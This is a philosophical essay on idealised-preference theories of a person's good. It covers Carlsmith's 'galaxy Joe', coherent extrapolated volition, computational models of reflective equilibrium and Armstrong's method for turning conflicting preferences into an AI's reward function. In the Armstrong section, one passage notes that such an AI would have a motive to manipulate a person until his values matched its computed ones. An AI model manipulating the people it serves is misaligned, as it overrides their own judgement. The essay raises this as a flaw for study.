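In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch questioned the motive for idealising. People replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other. Someone who thinks that Hanna's good is independent of her desires can correct her desires for the same reason. But a subjectivist thinks that her desires make things good for her, so it is unclear why they need correcting. Enoch accepts that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but he considers it ad hoc to adopt them for that reason. His official conclusion exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many full-information theorists have done this.

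Sobel answers that idealising gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them clean their palate between flavours and varies the order, in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. The tester doesn't need to know their favourite in advance. The independent facts here are about what each flavour tastes like, not about which is best. A desire based on a false idea of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it is.

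This answers Enoch as far as information is concerned. It doesn't explain why the adviser should also be calmer, kinder or more consistent than Hanna, since none of these traits gives the adviser a better idea of what an orchestra is like. The comparison with ice cream also assumes that the test doesn't change the taster's tastes. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, and he and other philosophers doubt that anything could provide one for every possible life.

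Railton has a different reply. He says that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, rather than the wants of Lonnie-Plus, make clear fluids good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus would want the fluids because of those facts. This fits dehydration well. But two advisers could know the same facts about Hanna and weigh them differently. Railton identifies the relevant facts as the ones A+ would rely on in forming his view, so if there is no single A+, it isn't clear which facts those are or how much each counts.

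### An adviser the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated a theory of this kind as roughly his best guess about ethics, and in 2021 he explained why it troubled him. On the version he discusses, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes (such as desires, judgements or commitments) towards it after idealisation.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips!" written in one slot of its program. Clippy could be made much more intelligent without changing its values, as long as the slot was left alone. But Clippy's values don't need idealising, because anyone can read them in the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something as definite as Clippy's instruction. The theorist therefore can't require idealisation to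 leave a person's values unchanged, because on this theory her values are whatever idealisation produces.

Carlsmith also thinks that philosophers underestimate how strange a fully informed person would be. Nothing like a human brain could hold all the facts, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the idealisation procedure himself. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has changed so much that his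 values are no longer human.

A more ordinary example raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly converts its readers to egoism, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as a revelation if she read it. Should her idealised self have read it? Carlsmith asks the same question about a bliss-producing machine whose users come to think that time in it is the highest good.

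One possible test is whether the same method of persuasion would have worked with any content. Values learned from an orator who could convince people of anything are suspect. But people also become attached to whatever town or family they grow up in, and few would want to give up those attachments. The novel passes the test anyway, because it persuades readers through what it says about egoism.

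### Choosing the procedure

The theorist needs some way to distinguish improvements from brainwashing. Carlsmith considers choosing the idealisation procedure by the person's actual attitudes, by her idealised attitudes, or independently of her attitudes.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. It is obviously useful for correcting mistakes about means, like those of a cafeteria customer who never noticed the fruit. Carlsmith's example is Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. But idealisers usually also want to settle conflicts among a person's basic desires, or remove a passion that she would reject if she knew she had adopted it to impress a friend. A better reason to insist on full information is that, if there are no independent facts about value, a person who has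 all the facts has nothing left to learn.

Even so, some people might prefer not to know everything, and it isn't obvious why the theory should require informing them against their will. Carlsmith also asks whether a dog's owner, deciding whether to have it put down, should consult a galaxy-sized mind that developed from the dog. Most people would find this absurd, but they would then have to explain why the human case is different. Full information also leaves the adviser with much the same conflicts. If knowing some of the facts doesn't help Hanna decide how much an income matters compared with music, it is hard to see why knowing the rest would.

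To resolve those conflicts, the procedure needs further rules, such as how far to trust intuitions about cases and how far to prefer simple principles. Scientists prefer simple theories because they think these are more likely to be true, but that reason doesn't apply here, where there is no independent truth to find. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares this situation to making a map without a territory, where the correct map is whichever one the map-maker draws. Other proposals, such as having many copies of a person debate and vote, need rules for debating and voting. The theorist also has to decide whether the person should reflect when calm or when emotional. Each of these decisions seems to involve a judgement about what matters. Ngo similarly denies that there is any canonical ideal version of a person.

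Perhaps the person's own attitudes should select the procedure, so that calm reflection counts because she trusts it more than anger. But she may be as conflicted about procedures as she is about careers. Carlsmith imagines someone whose choice of procedure depends on the weather, his breakfast and the books he has recently read. His view of which choice best represents him may also depend on the weather.

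It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should overrule all other attitudes. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Idealisers usually side with the second desire, but they need to explain why a desire about desires has more authority. Attitudes about procedures can be mistaken too. A person may endorse a way of reflecting, discover that it would make her give up something she cherishes, and reasonably conclude that the method was flawed. She might also favour a procedure that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned much.

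Replying that she wouldn't favour that procedure if she were better informed is circular, because it appeals to her idealised attitudes, and we need a procedure to find out what those are. One could require only that a procedure *ratify* itself, so that whoever comes out of it approves of having gone through it. But this doesn't single out one history, since an altruist is glad of her own whether or not it includes reading the novel, and skilful brainwashing would also meet the requirement.

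Adding more checks doesn't help either. Suppose ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, and another ten approve each step after a thousand years of their own thinking. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies, or at one layer of checking. In ordinary life, people can reasonably stop reflecting when they run out of time. But this procedure is supposed to define what is valuable, so if a longer one would give a different answer, the theorist has to explain why the shorter one is correct.

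### Would the advisers agree?

These choices would matter less if every reasonable procedure gave the same result. Michael Smith made an even stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that different people would all agree about what to do in the same circumstances if they were fully rational. On his account, what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which involves being well informed and revising her desires to make them more coherent and unified. As evidence that people would agree, he pointed out that moral argument has often led to agreement, and that lasting disagreements may have other causes, such as deference to religious authority.

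Coherence doesn't seem strong enough to produce this convergence. Someone who wanted only to maximise the number of bricks would be perfectly coherent, and Ines could make her preferences coherent in three different ways. The evidence from moral argument has some weight, but people who argue with each other usually share a language, institutions and much of their upbringing, while Smith's claim covers every rational creature. A theory of Hanna's good requires agreement only among her improved selves. They start with the same body and the same past, which makes agreement more likely, though the novel and the two months of work show how it could fail.

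Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, allows for such failures. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable and could go in several directions, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes cohere and hold back where they don't. A commenter objected in 2008 that a person's mood when she hears an argument could affect which arguments she trusts later, so tiny accidents might lead to very different conclusions. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would hold back in that case, but if divergence is common, it will have little to act on.

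### What every adviser accepts

One can apply the same restraint to the good of a single person, and count only what all the acceptable advisers agree on:

x is better than y for p if and only if I(p, m, o) ranks x above y for every acceptable m and o.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* proposes that if some of his well-informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable. He says we shouldn't expect a good theory of well-being to rank them, just as we shouldn't expect a definition of "bald" to classify every head.

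If each adviser's preferences are transitive, the shared ones are too. If all of them rank x above y and y above z, then all of them rank x above z. But the shared ranking has a gap wherever two advisers disagree, and adding advisers can create more gaps but can't fill any, as was true of adding contexts for Bernheim and Rangel.

Letting the majority decide would close some of these gaps, but it can bring back inconsistency. Suppose three procedures would each produce an adviser with a different one of Ines's three possible rankings of the flats: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three advisers rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. The majority's preferences therefore form the same circle Ines began with, even though each adviser is consistent.

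Partial agreement could still be useful. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealisation of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do either, even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. He thinks philosophers can demand too much precision here, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference.

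How many of Hanna's preferences all her advisers share depends heavily on which advisers are acceptable. If we admitted one whom brainwashing had left with all her preferences reversed, they would share none, but we can exclude him without an exact definition. The egoist novel is a harder case. Her altruism may be safe if reading the novel counts as brainwashing, but if reading it is part of being fully informed, some of her advisers may not accept altruism. The borderline case then affects something central to her life, which makes the reply that most concepts have blurred edges less reassuring.

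### Deciding what to value

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, accepts that reflection may leave a person's values underdefined, meaning that nothing about her beliefs and psychology would pick out one set of values as hers. He imagines her in the best possible conditions, with unlimited time and a helpful AI assistant, and points out that she still has to make many judgement calls, including what to study, which experiments to try and when to stop. He doubts that more knowledge would make the right answers stand out. If she stays completely open-minded, she may never finish. At some point she has to start forming *convictions*, opinions she protects from further change, and he thinks there is no time to start that is correct for everyone.

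Gloor argues that only a person with no firm convictions loses nothing by keeping an open mind for as long as possible. If all good procedures lead to the same values, she will find them, and if they don't, one result is as good as another for her. But someone who has built her life around a cause could reflect her way out of it and end up with values that a slightly different course of reflection would not have produced, which would be a real loss by her present standards.

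His reply is persuasive when the conviction doesn't rest on a mistake. Alfred is devoted to his puppy, but he should still want somebody to tell him it is a robot. Hanna has no conviction about her career to protect, so she has good reason to keep looking.

Gloor doesn't think underdefined values are always a problem. A person can understand her options and be content to leave some questions open. It becomes a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known her values were underdefined. For example, she may have put off forming convictions because she thought there were correct ones to discover.

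Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values in part. Borrowing a distinction from Chang, he calls it passive to treat one's ideal self as an authority whose views one can only try to discover. He illustrates the problem with a simple theory on which a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, the theory implies only that she should do whatever she would do in her present situation, which is what she is trying to work out. She has no better-informed self to consult, so at some point she just has to choose.

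Carlsmith therefore thinks that theories of idealised preference need to be more like existentialism. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. He still thinks ideal selves are worth consulting. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere, see other people's lives vividly and eventually found a civilisation of ghosts. He would trust the early reports more than his own opinions. As the ghosts became harder to understand, he would trust them less, and he thinks that deciding whether to follow them would become less like discovering something and more like making a choice.

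This lets a person fill gaps, but it makes her choices look arbitrary. If no standard favours music, it is hard to say how choosing it differs from tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer, though he notes that, unlike someone who picks one of two identical tins from a shelf, a person who makes such a choice isn't indifferent afterwards.

Creating values doesn't guarantee they will be consistent either. In the later essay, Carlsmith considers a person who thinks it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and sees no morally significant difference between the two cases. A realist will say that one of these beliefs must be false, but someone who thinks she creates her own values could keep all three. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this, but he isn't satisfied with two common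 arguments against it. One appeals to a basic preference for consistency, which would be just one preference among many, and the other to the danger of money pumps.

Even if Hanna could have a fully informed adviser, the adviser might know every fact about law and music and still have to choose between them. If the adviser chose music, Hanna would learn something interesting about herself, but she could still decide to become a lawyer.

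## Reflective equilibrium as a computer model: whether revision settles, and where

Hanna's adviser would need rules for when to trust a principle and when to trust a judgement about a case. Reflective equilibrium needs such rules too, but its defenders have mostly described it in metaphors, such as going back and forth until principles and judgements "fit". That makes it hard to check whether the revision ever ends, or whether repeating it would give the same result. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) proposed rules exact enough to run on a computer.

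### The parts of the model

The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. Valid arguments link some of the sentences, so accepting one can require accepting or rejecting another. N is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no commitment either way on some sentences. Her *theory* is a set of sentences from the same pool, called its principles, which must be consistent with each other given all the arguments. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

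Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

- *Account*, A = 1 − (a/N)², measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The mismatch a goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but she has no commitment on.
- *Systematicity*, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², is higher for theories that derive a lot from a little. Here p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
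- *Faithfulness*, F = 1 − (f/N)², measures how much of her starting point she has kept. f is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set αA to 0.35, αS to 0.55 and αF to 0.10.

The person starts with her initial commitments and any theory. Holding her commitments fixed, she adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she holds that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps until a full round changes nothing. If several options tie for the highest Z, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

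Beisbart and colleagues call the result a *full* equilibrium if no other combination of commitments and theory scores higher, and if her commitments are exactly the sentences that follow from her theory.

### Four sentences about killing and saving

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The pool has four sentences:

- J: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
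- D: A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- P: A bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five people.
- K: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

K implies that J and P are true and that D is false. Suppose Nora starts by accepting J, D and P, and has no view on K. Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

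Nora first looks for a theory. If she chooses K, it contradicts her commitment to D, which costs 1, and it settles K itself, on which she has no commitment, which costs 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Systematicity is 1, because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1, because she hasn't changed any commitments yet. The score is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942. Some of the alternatives match her judgements better, but none scores as high:

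| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| J, D and P | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| J and D | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| J | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 |

With K as her theory, she reconsiders her commitments. She scores 0.966 if she accepts K and keeps D, and 0.991 if she accepts K and suspends judgement on D. If she accepts K and rejects D, account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375, and she scores 0.994. So she rejects D and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. In the next round, K is still the best theory and her commitments stay the same, so she stops in a full equilibrium.

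The outcome depends heavily on the weights. The theory made up of J, D and P beats K in the first step if account has more than two and a half times the weight of systematicity. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, Nora adopts that theory, adds the negation of K to her commitments, and stops with a score of 0.950. She would score 0.994 if she accepted K and rejected D, but changing only her theory or only her commitments lowers her score, so she would have to change both at once.

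### How often the process finds the best state

Getting stuck like this was rare in the first simulations. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of initial commitments from a pool of seven sentences, and 95 percent of the end points had the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88 percent did.

Less favourable tests gave lower figures. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) used pools of six to nine sentences with randomly generated arguments and 36 combinations of weights. According to their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, about 75 percent of runs of the original model ended in a best-scoring state. They also tested a more realistic version, in which a person can change her attitude to only one sentence in each step instead of comparing every possible theory or set of commitments. With the same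 scoring formulas, only 35 percent of its runs ended in a best-scoring state, and it did worse as the pool grew.

Full equilibria were much rarer, making up 9.3 percent of the original model's end points in *Full RE States*, another chapter of the same report. Their share also fell in larger pools. But many of the 36 combinations of weights suit the model badly. With the weights used for Nora, which Freivogel picked because they produce many full equilibria, about half of his 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium.

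Nine sentences is very few for a moral question. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle that involves more than a hundred. Since a person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, a hundred sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, a 48-digit number. No person or computer could compare them all, so the version with small steps is probably the better guide to what people can do.

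### One person, several equilibria

Even someone who always finds a best-scoring state may have several to choose from. In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that, with the original formulas, 62 percent of set-ups had more than one best-scoring state, and the average number was about five.

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences, s₁ to s₇. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄ and s₅ and rules out s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆ and s₇ and rules out s₄. Someone who starts by accepting s₃ to s₇ can organise most of her commitments under s₁ or s₂, but not both, because the two contradict each other. If she settles on s₁, she accepts s₄ and rejects s₆, and if she settles on s₂, she does the reverse. Both outcomes are full equilibria with the same score, and a random choice in the first step decides which one she reaches.

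The tie depends on a symmetry that real moral questions may lack. When Beisbart and colleagues had her start by rejecting s₆ instead of accepting it, only the equilibrium based on s₁ remained. Freivogel's results are also more encouraging than the 62 percent figure alone. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 led to only one. From the remaining starting points, almost a quarter, the same person with the same judgements, arguments and weights could still reach different conclusions without breaking any rule.

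Ines's three rankings of the flats were similarly tied before any reflection, but the tie here remains after a person has done all the reflecting the model allows.

### Equilibrium with gaps

Both of these equilibria also leave a gap in the person's views. If she settles on s₂, she has no view on s₃, and if she settles on s₁, she has no view on s₇. She started by accepting both s₃ and s₇, and nothing she has learned counts against either.

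She drops s₃ because, with s₂ as her theory, the formulas give her a score of 0.9918 without it and 0.9908 with it. By keeping a commitment that her theory doesn't imply, she loses more in account than she gains in faithfulness. Adding s₃ to her theory as a second principle would let her answer all seven questions, but it would lower her score to 0.9867. Reflection creates a gap in this example, although it is supposed to fill gaps by extending principles to new cases, because the person values a tidy theory more than a complete one.

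An equilibrium can contain much less than this. Suppose Nora gave up every commitment except J and made J her whole theory. Account and systematicity would both be 1 and faithfulness would be 0.75, so she would score 0.975. That is only 0.019 less than she scores with a verdict on all four sentences, and no single revision of her theory or her commitments would raise her score. Systematicity doesn't lower it, because any theory with one principle scores 1, however little follows from it. In *Trivial Endpoints*, Freivogel and Cacean treat this as a shortcoming. States with one commitment and one principle made up only 0.9 percent of the best-scoring states in the original model, but 8.1 percent in a version without the squares in the formulas.

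If the model lowered the score for every unanswered question, the person in the first example would have a reason to keep s₃, which she accepted at the start. But suppose the pool also contained a sentence that she had never had a view on and that no argument connected to the others. The penalty would give her a reason to accept or reject it, but both would score the same, so she would have to choose arbitrarily.

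Other formal accounts allow gaps too. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) defines equilibrium in terms of how probable a person finds competing theories, and shows that the claims she accepts must then be consistent and include everything that follows from them. She can meet both conditions without having a view on every question. Nissan-Rozen is more pessimistic. He represents a person with inconsistent moral judgements as uncertain which of them are true, and tries to extend the standard theory of rational choice to her case. He reaches a result that he thinks makes it very difficult, if not impossible, to arrive at a complete moral theory by this kind of reasoning.

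### Different starting points

Critics of reflective equilibrium have worried more about disagreement between people than about ties within one person. To study such disagreement, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each one to two simulated people with different initial commitments. In 2,444 of these pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium to reach. They reached the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent.

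He also used a weaker test, under which two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept all of both without contradiction. Before reflection, 7 percent of pairs were compatible, compared with 31 percent afterwards. Some of this increase comes from removing contradictions within each person's commitments, rather than from people coming closer together. Many of the simulated people started with commitments that contradicted themselves, which can't be compatible with anyone else's, whereas a full equilibrium is always consistent. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 17 percent became incompatible after reflection.

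This kind of agreement is easier when people have no view on some sentences. As Freivogel points out, two compatible people differ only where one has a view on a sentence and the other has none. If both had a view on every sentence, they would be compatible only if they agreed about everything. So requiring total systems would turn some of the agreement in these simulations into conflict.

In further simulations, Freivogel started from every possible non-empty set of commitments, 2,186 for each of 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set of arguments, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore rules out most combinations of views. But for every sentence, in all 30 cases, some starting points led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

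The people in this model never talk to each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to find out when a whole community would come to share an equilibrium. Every individual in their model is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but they found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

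### Whether revision has to stop

Daniel Bonevac argued in *Reflection Without Equilibrium* (2004) that a person who keeps revising her principles and judgements may never settle. According to Freivogel, Bonevac drew on belief revision theory, the formal study of how to change beliefs when new information conflicts with them, and also argued that the order of revisions affects the outcome.

In the model, revision always stops. After the first choice of theory, a person changes her theory or her commitments only if the change raises her score, so she can never return to a state she has left. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so she eventually runs out of improvements.

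This argument fails with infinitely many sentences because there might be no best state, whereas a finite pool always has at least one. A person's score could rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on without ever reaching a maximum, and she could change her mind about the trolley at every step. (The formulas would fail too, since they divide by N, but someone could devise others.)

Nobody has infinitely many moral opinions, so a defender could call the finite model the realistic one. But the model includes every relevant sentence from the start, while people keep thinking of new cases and principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that an equilibrium may not be stable, because new elements can arise in a person's thinking. If they keep arising, her views may settle after each one without ever becoming permanent.

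The outcome of reflection also depends on when new sentences are introduced. Suppose a friend tells Nora about a fifth sentence, R, which states that one may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people but may not create a new one, and suppose R implies J, D and P. If Nora hears about R before she starts, she adopts it as her theory, keeps all three of her original judgements and ends with a perfect score of 1. If she hears about it after settling on K, she compares it with her revised commitments, which include K and the rejection of D. R now fits badly, so she rejects it and keeps her current position, with a score of 0.996. Although she considers the same five sentences in both cases, only hearing about R at the start leads her to conclude that the bystander may divert the trolley. Freivogel notes that the random choice between ties is the only source of path dependence in the original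 model, but this is true only because nobody in that model hears of a new principle partway through.

Even with a pool of only four sentences, revision is guaranteed to end only if the weights stay the same. With K as her theory, Nora does best to reject D if account has more weight than faithfulness, and to accept it again if faithfulness has more. Suppose that on some days she uses the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and on others, when she feels more attached to her original judgements, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. She will then go back and forth about the bystander for as long as she keeps switching between these weights. The experiments on order and wording show that context can affect people's judgements about cases. If it also affects how much they care about simplicity or about keeping their old opinions, they might never settle, however few questions they consider.

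Bonevac and the modellers can therefore both be right. Revision must end if the pool of sentences is finite and known from the start, and if the person's standards don't change. The existence of a best state also depends on the pool being finite, and all the percentages come from very small pools. Ties and gaps appear even in a pool of seven sentences. Freivogel expects more ties in realistic cases, although the average number of best states didn't increase between pools of six and nine sentences.

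### Whether equilibrium is enough

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different objection in 2010. They were willing to grant that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but denied that people with different starting points would reach the same one. They also denied that reaching an equilibrium is enough to justify a view. Someone might be confident, after calm reflection, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If he finds principles that fit this judgement, he is in equilibrium, but hardly anyone would call his view reasonable.

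Such a person is easy to construct in the model. He can start by accepting any consistent principle, however vile, and everything that follows from it. He can then adopt the principle as his theory at once. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1, so he has a perfect score and never revises anything. If the principle also settles every sentence in the pool, his system is complete, consistent and stable, even though reflection has not improved it.

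One could try to exclude the man who believes in random killing by allowing only reasonable judgements as starting points. But then most of the justification would happen before the method began, in deciding which judgements are reasonable. *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, a reply to critics of the method, argues that it can produce reasonable commitments without a strong filter on starting judgements. In the model, this is true of people whose bad judgements conflict with their other judgements, but not of him, because he has no such conflict. Nora did give up a judgement because of a conflict, though opinions differ on whether it was a bad one.

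Freivogel's answer is to look at other people. If people in a group reach drastically different equilibria, they should suspect that some of them haven't finished, and revise their views in light of the disagreement. This would help with anyone who treats other people's judgements as evidence about his own. But someone can also be in equilibrium while believing that everyone who disagrees with him is corrupt, and he will then expect their disagreement.

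## Bacon, slimness and liposuction: building one ranking out of conflicting preferences

The simulated people in these models could stop with unanswered questions, or with several equally good sets of answers. A machine acting on somebody's behalf still has to choose what to do. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018) proposed a procedure that always ends in a single ranking. An AI would study one person's conflicting preferences and turn them into a reward function, which gives every possible future a number. A ranking by numbers can't contain a circle or a gap, so the result would be complete and consistent, but it is less clear how well it would still reflect the person's values.

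Armstrong wants the result to be "adequate" and doesn't claim that it would be uniquely correct. An adequate result wouldn't lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value would have a strong influence on it unless the person's other values firmly opposed it. He thinks people who look for elegance tend either to ignore most of what humans care about, as theories that count only pleasure do, or to analyse a tiny part of it very thoroughly, as the trolley problem literature does.

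### Adding up Joe's values

The AI starts with a list of statements that the person might accept. Each statement has a *weight*, from 0 to 1, for how strongly he holds it. It also has *endorsements*, which measure how far it approves or disapproves of particular rewards. A reward here is a score for one aspect of his life. The AI combines them like this:

Score = Σᵣ max(0, Σᵥ w(v) × e(v, r)) × r

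For each reward r, the method multiplies the weight of every statement v by that statement's endorsement of r, then adds up the results. If the total is negative, it uses 0 instead. It then multiplies each reward by its total and adds the products.

Armstrong's example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose the man is Joe, the cafeteria customer, and he accepts "I like eating bacon" with a weight of 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" with a weight of 0.5. Each statement fully endorses its own reward. These weights are illustrative, as are the other numbers for Joe below. In Armstrong's version, always indulging gives 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and never indulging gives 0 for bacon and 1 for slimness. Suppose eating bacon only at weekends gives 0.6 for bacon and 0.8 for slimness.

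| | Bacon | Slimness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bacon at weekends | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The AI would recommend bacon at weekends, a compromise that neither value would have favoured by itself.

But the answer depends on the units. If slimness ran from 0 to 4, with the other numbers in proportion, giving up bacon would score 2.00 and eating it at weekends 1.96, so Joe would have to give it up. Armstrong acknowledges that the rewards need a common scale but sets the problem aside. SuperReasoner had the same problem when he tried to weigh health against enjoyment.

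The rule about negative totals is for values that Joe disowns. Suppose he also accepts, with a weight of 0.7, the statement "I'm not worried about my weight", which has an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The total for slimness would be 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and an AI that used this number would try to make Joe fat. But Joe only wants slimness not to count, so the rule sets its total to 0.

Statements can also endorse or reject each other, which could make the calculation circular. To avoid this, Armstrong puts the statements in order, lets each one adjust only those that come after it, and averages the results over all possible orders. Suppose "I should plan more" and "I should be more spontaneous" each have a weight of 0.5 and completely reject each other. Whichever comes first keeps its 0.5 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 0.25.

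### A question Joe has never considered

With liposuction, surgery to remove fat, Joe could eat bacon every day and still be slim, for a score of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that the surgery costs nothing. Joe has never thought about liposuction, so "I want to avoid liposuction" currently has a weight of 0, and the AI would book the surgery. The weight would also be 0 if he had considered surgery and didn't mind it.

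The AI can predict what view Joe would form of liposuction. He will oppose it if he hears a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by..." and favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". Let the weight be 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. Surgery is the best option only if the weight is below 0.34, the difference between 1.10 and the 0.76 that Joe can get from bacon at weekends.

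Armstrong proposes averaging the weight over Joe's possible futures, with less importance for opinions he would form later. He leaves out futures in which Joe never forms an opinion on the matter, and those in which the AI has had undue influence on him. The permitted futures don't have to be ones that will really happen. If we ignore the discount for later opinions, the results are as follows:

| Permitted futures | Average weight | Best score without surgery | Best score with surgery |
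|---|---|---|---|
| All "lazy" | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| Half "lazy", half "efficient" | 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 40% "lazy", 60% "efficient" | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| All "efficient" | 0 | 0.76 | 1.10 |

Joe is the same man in every row, but he has surgery only in the last two. To choose a row, the AI has to decide how often Joe would hear each description of the operation if the AI left him alone. A surgeon, a friend and an advertiser would describe it differently, and it's hard to say what a natural mixture of their descriptions would be. Armstrong calls the definition of the permitted futures vitally important and says he still has to supply it. If the AI counted only what all the future Joes agreed on, some preferences would stay undecided. Averaging settles them, but it relies on a probability that Joe's own values don't provide.

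Correcting a false belief can leave just as much undecided. Suppose Joe thinks he may eat pigs because they have no souls, and that liposuction would defile the human body, which has one. Then he stops believing in souls. Armstrong describes three common reactions. Joe might decide that he really cared about minds capable of complex thought and suffering, and give up bacon. He might conclude that nothing can be defiled if there are no souls, and accept surgery. Or he might keep both old opinions and now say that eating pork is natural and traditional. Armstrong hopes that the permitted futures would show which way Joe wants to go, but if he could go any of these ways, the result would again be an average.

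### Values that no future self holds

If half of the permitted futures are of each kind, the AI acts on a weight of 0.4. But Joe will live in only one future, where the weight will be either 0.8 or 0, so no future Joe will have the value the AI is promoting. A Joe who doesn't mind surgery may well object to being denied bacon on a Tuesday. Armstrong adds that a person could reasonably want his values to match those the AI has computed for him. An AI that took this wish into account would have a motive to manipulate him until his values matched.

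A weighted sum is also a poor fit for some people, because it mixes together all the values they hold. Armstrong has the impression that some total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare, would strongly prefer following their theory completely to mixing it with even 0.01 percent of something else.

Other people don't like being told what they want. If the AI announces Joe's true values, he may reject them on principle, as he would any others it announced. Armstrong isn't sure how serious this is. If Joe would object equally to every answer, the AI can ignore his objection, since it gives no reason to prefer one answer over another. If he would object to some answers more than others, the AI can take his annoyance into account when choosing between them.

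### From partial preferences to a utility function

In 2019, Armstrong expanded the method into a research agenda. Its basic units are *partial preferences*, which he had defined in *Partial preferences and models* (2019). A person deciding whether to walk or run home thinks about a few things, such as how tired she is, and takes the rest of the world for granted. Let y be the part she is thinking about and z the background. She partially prefers y⁺ to y⁻ if

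(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z in Z,

where Z contains only backgrounds in the normal range. The size of Sweden's economy makes no difference to her walk, unless it has suddenly dropped to zero. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a more general one that allows any transitive ranking, including one with gaps.

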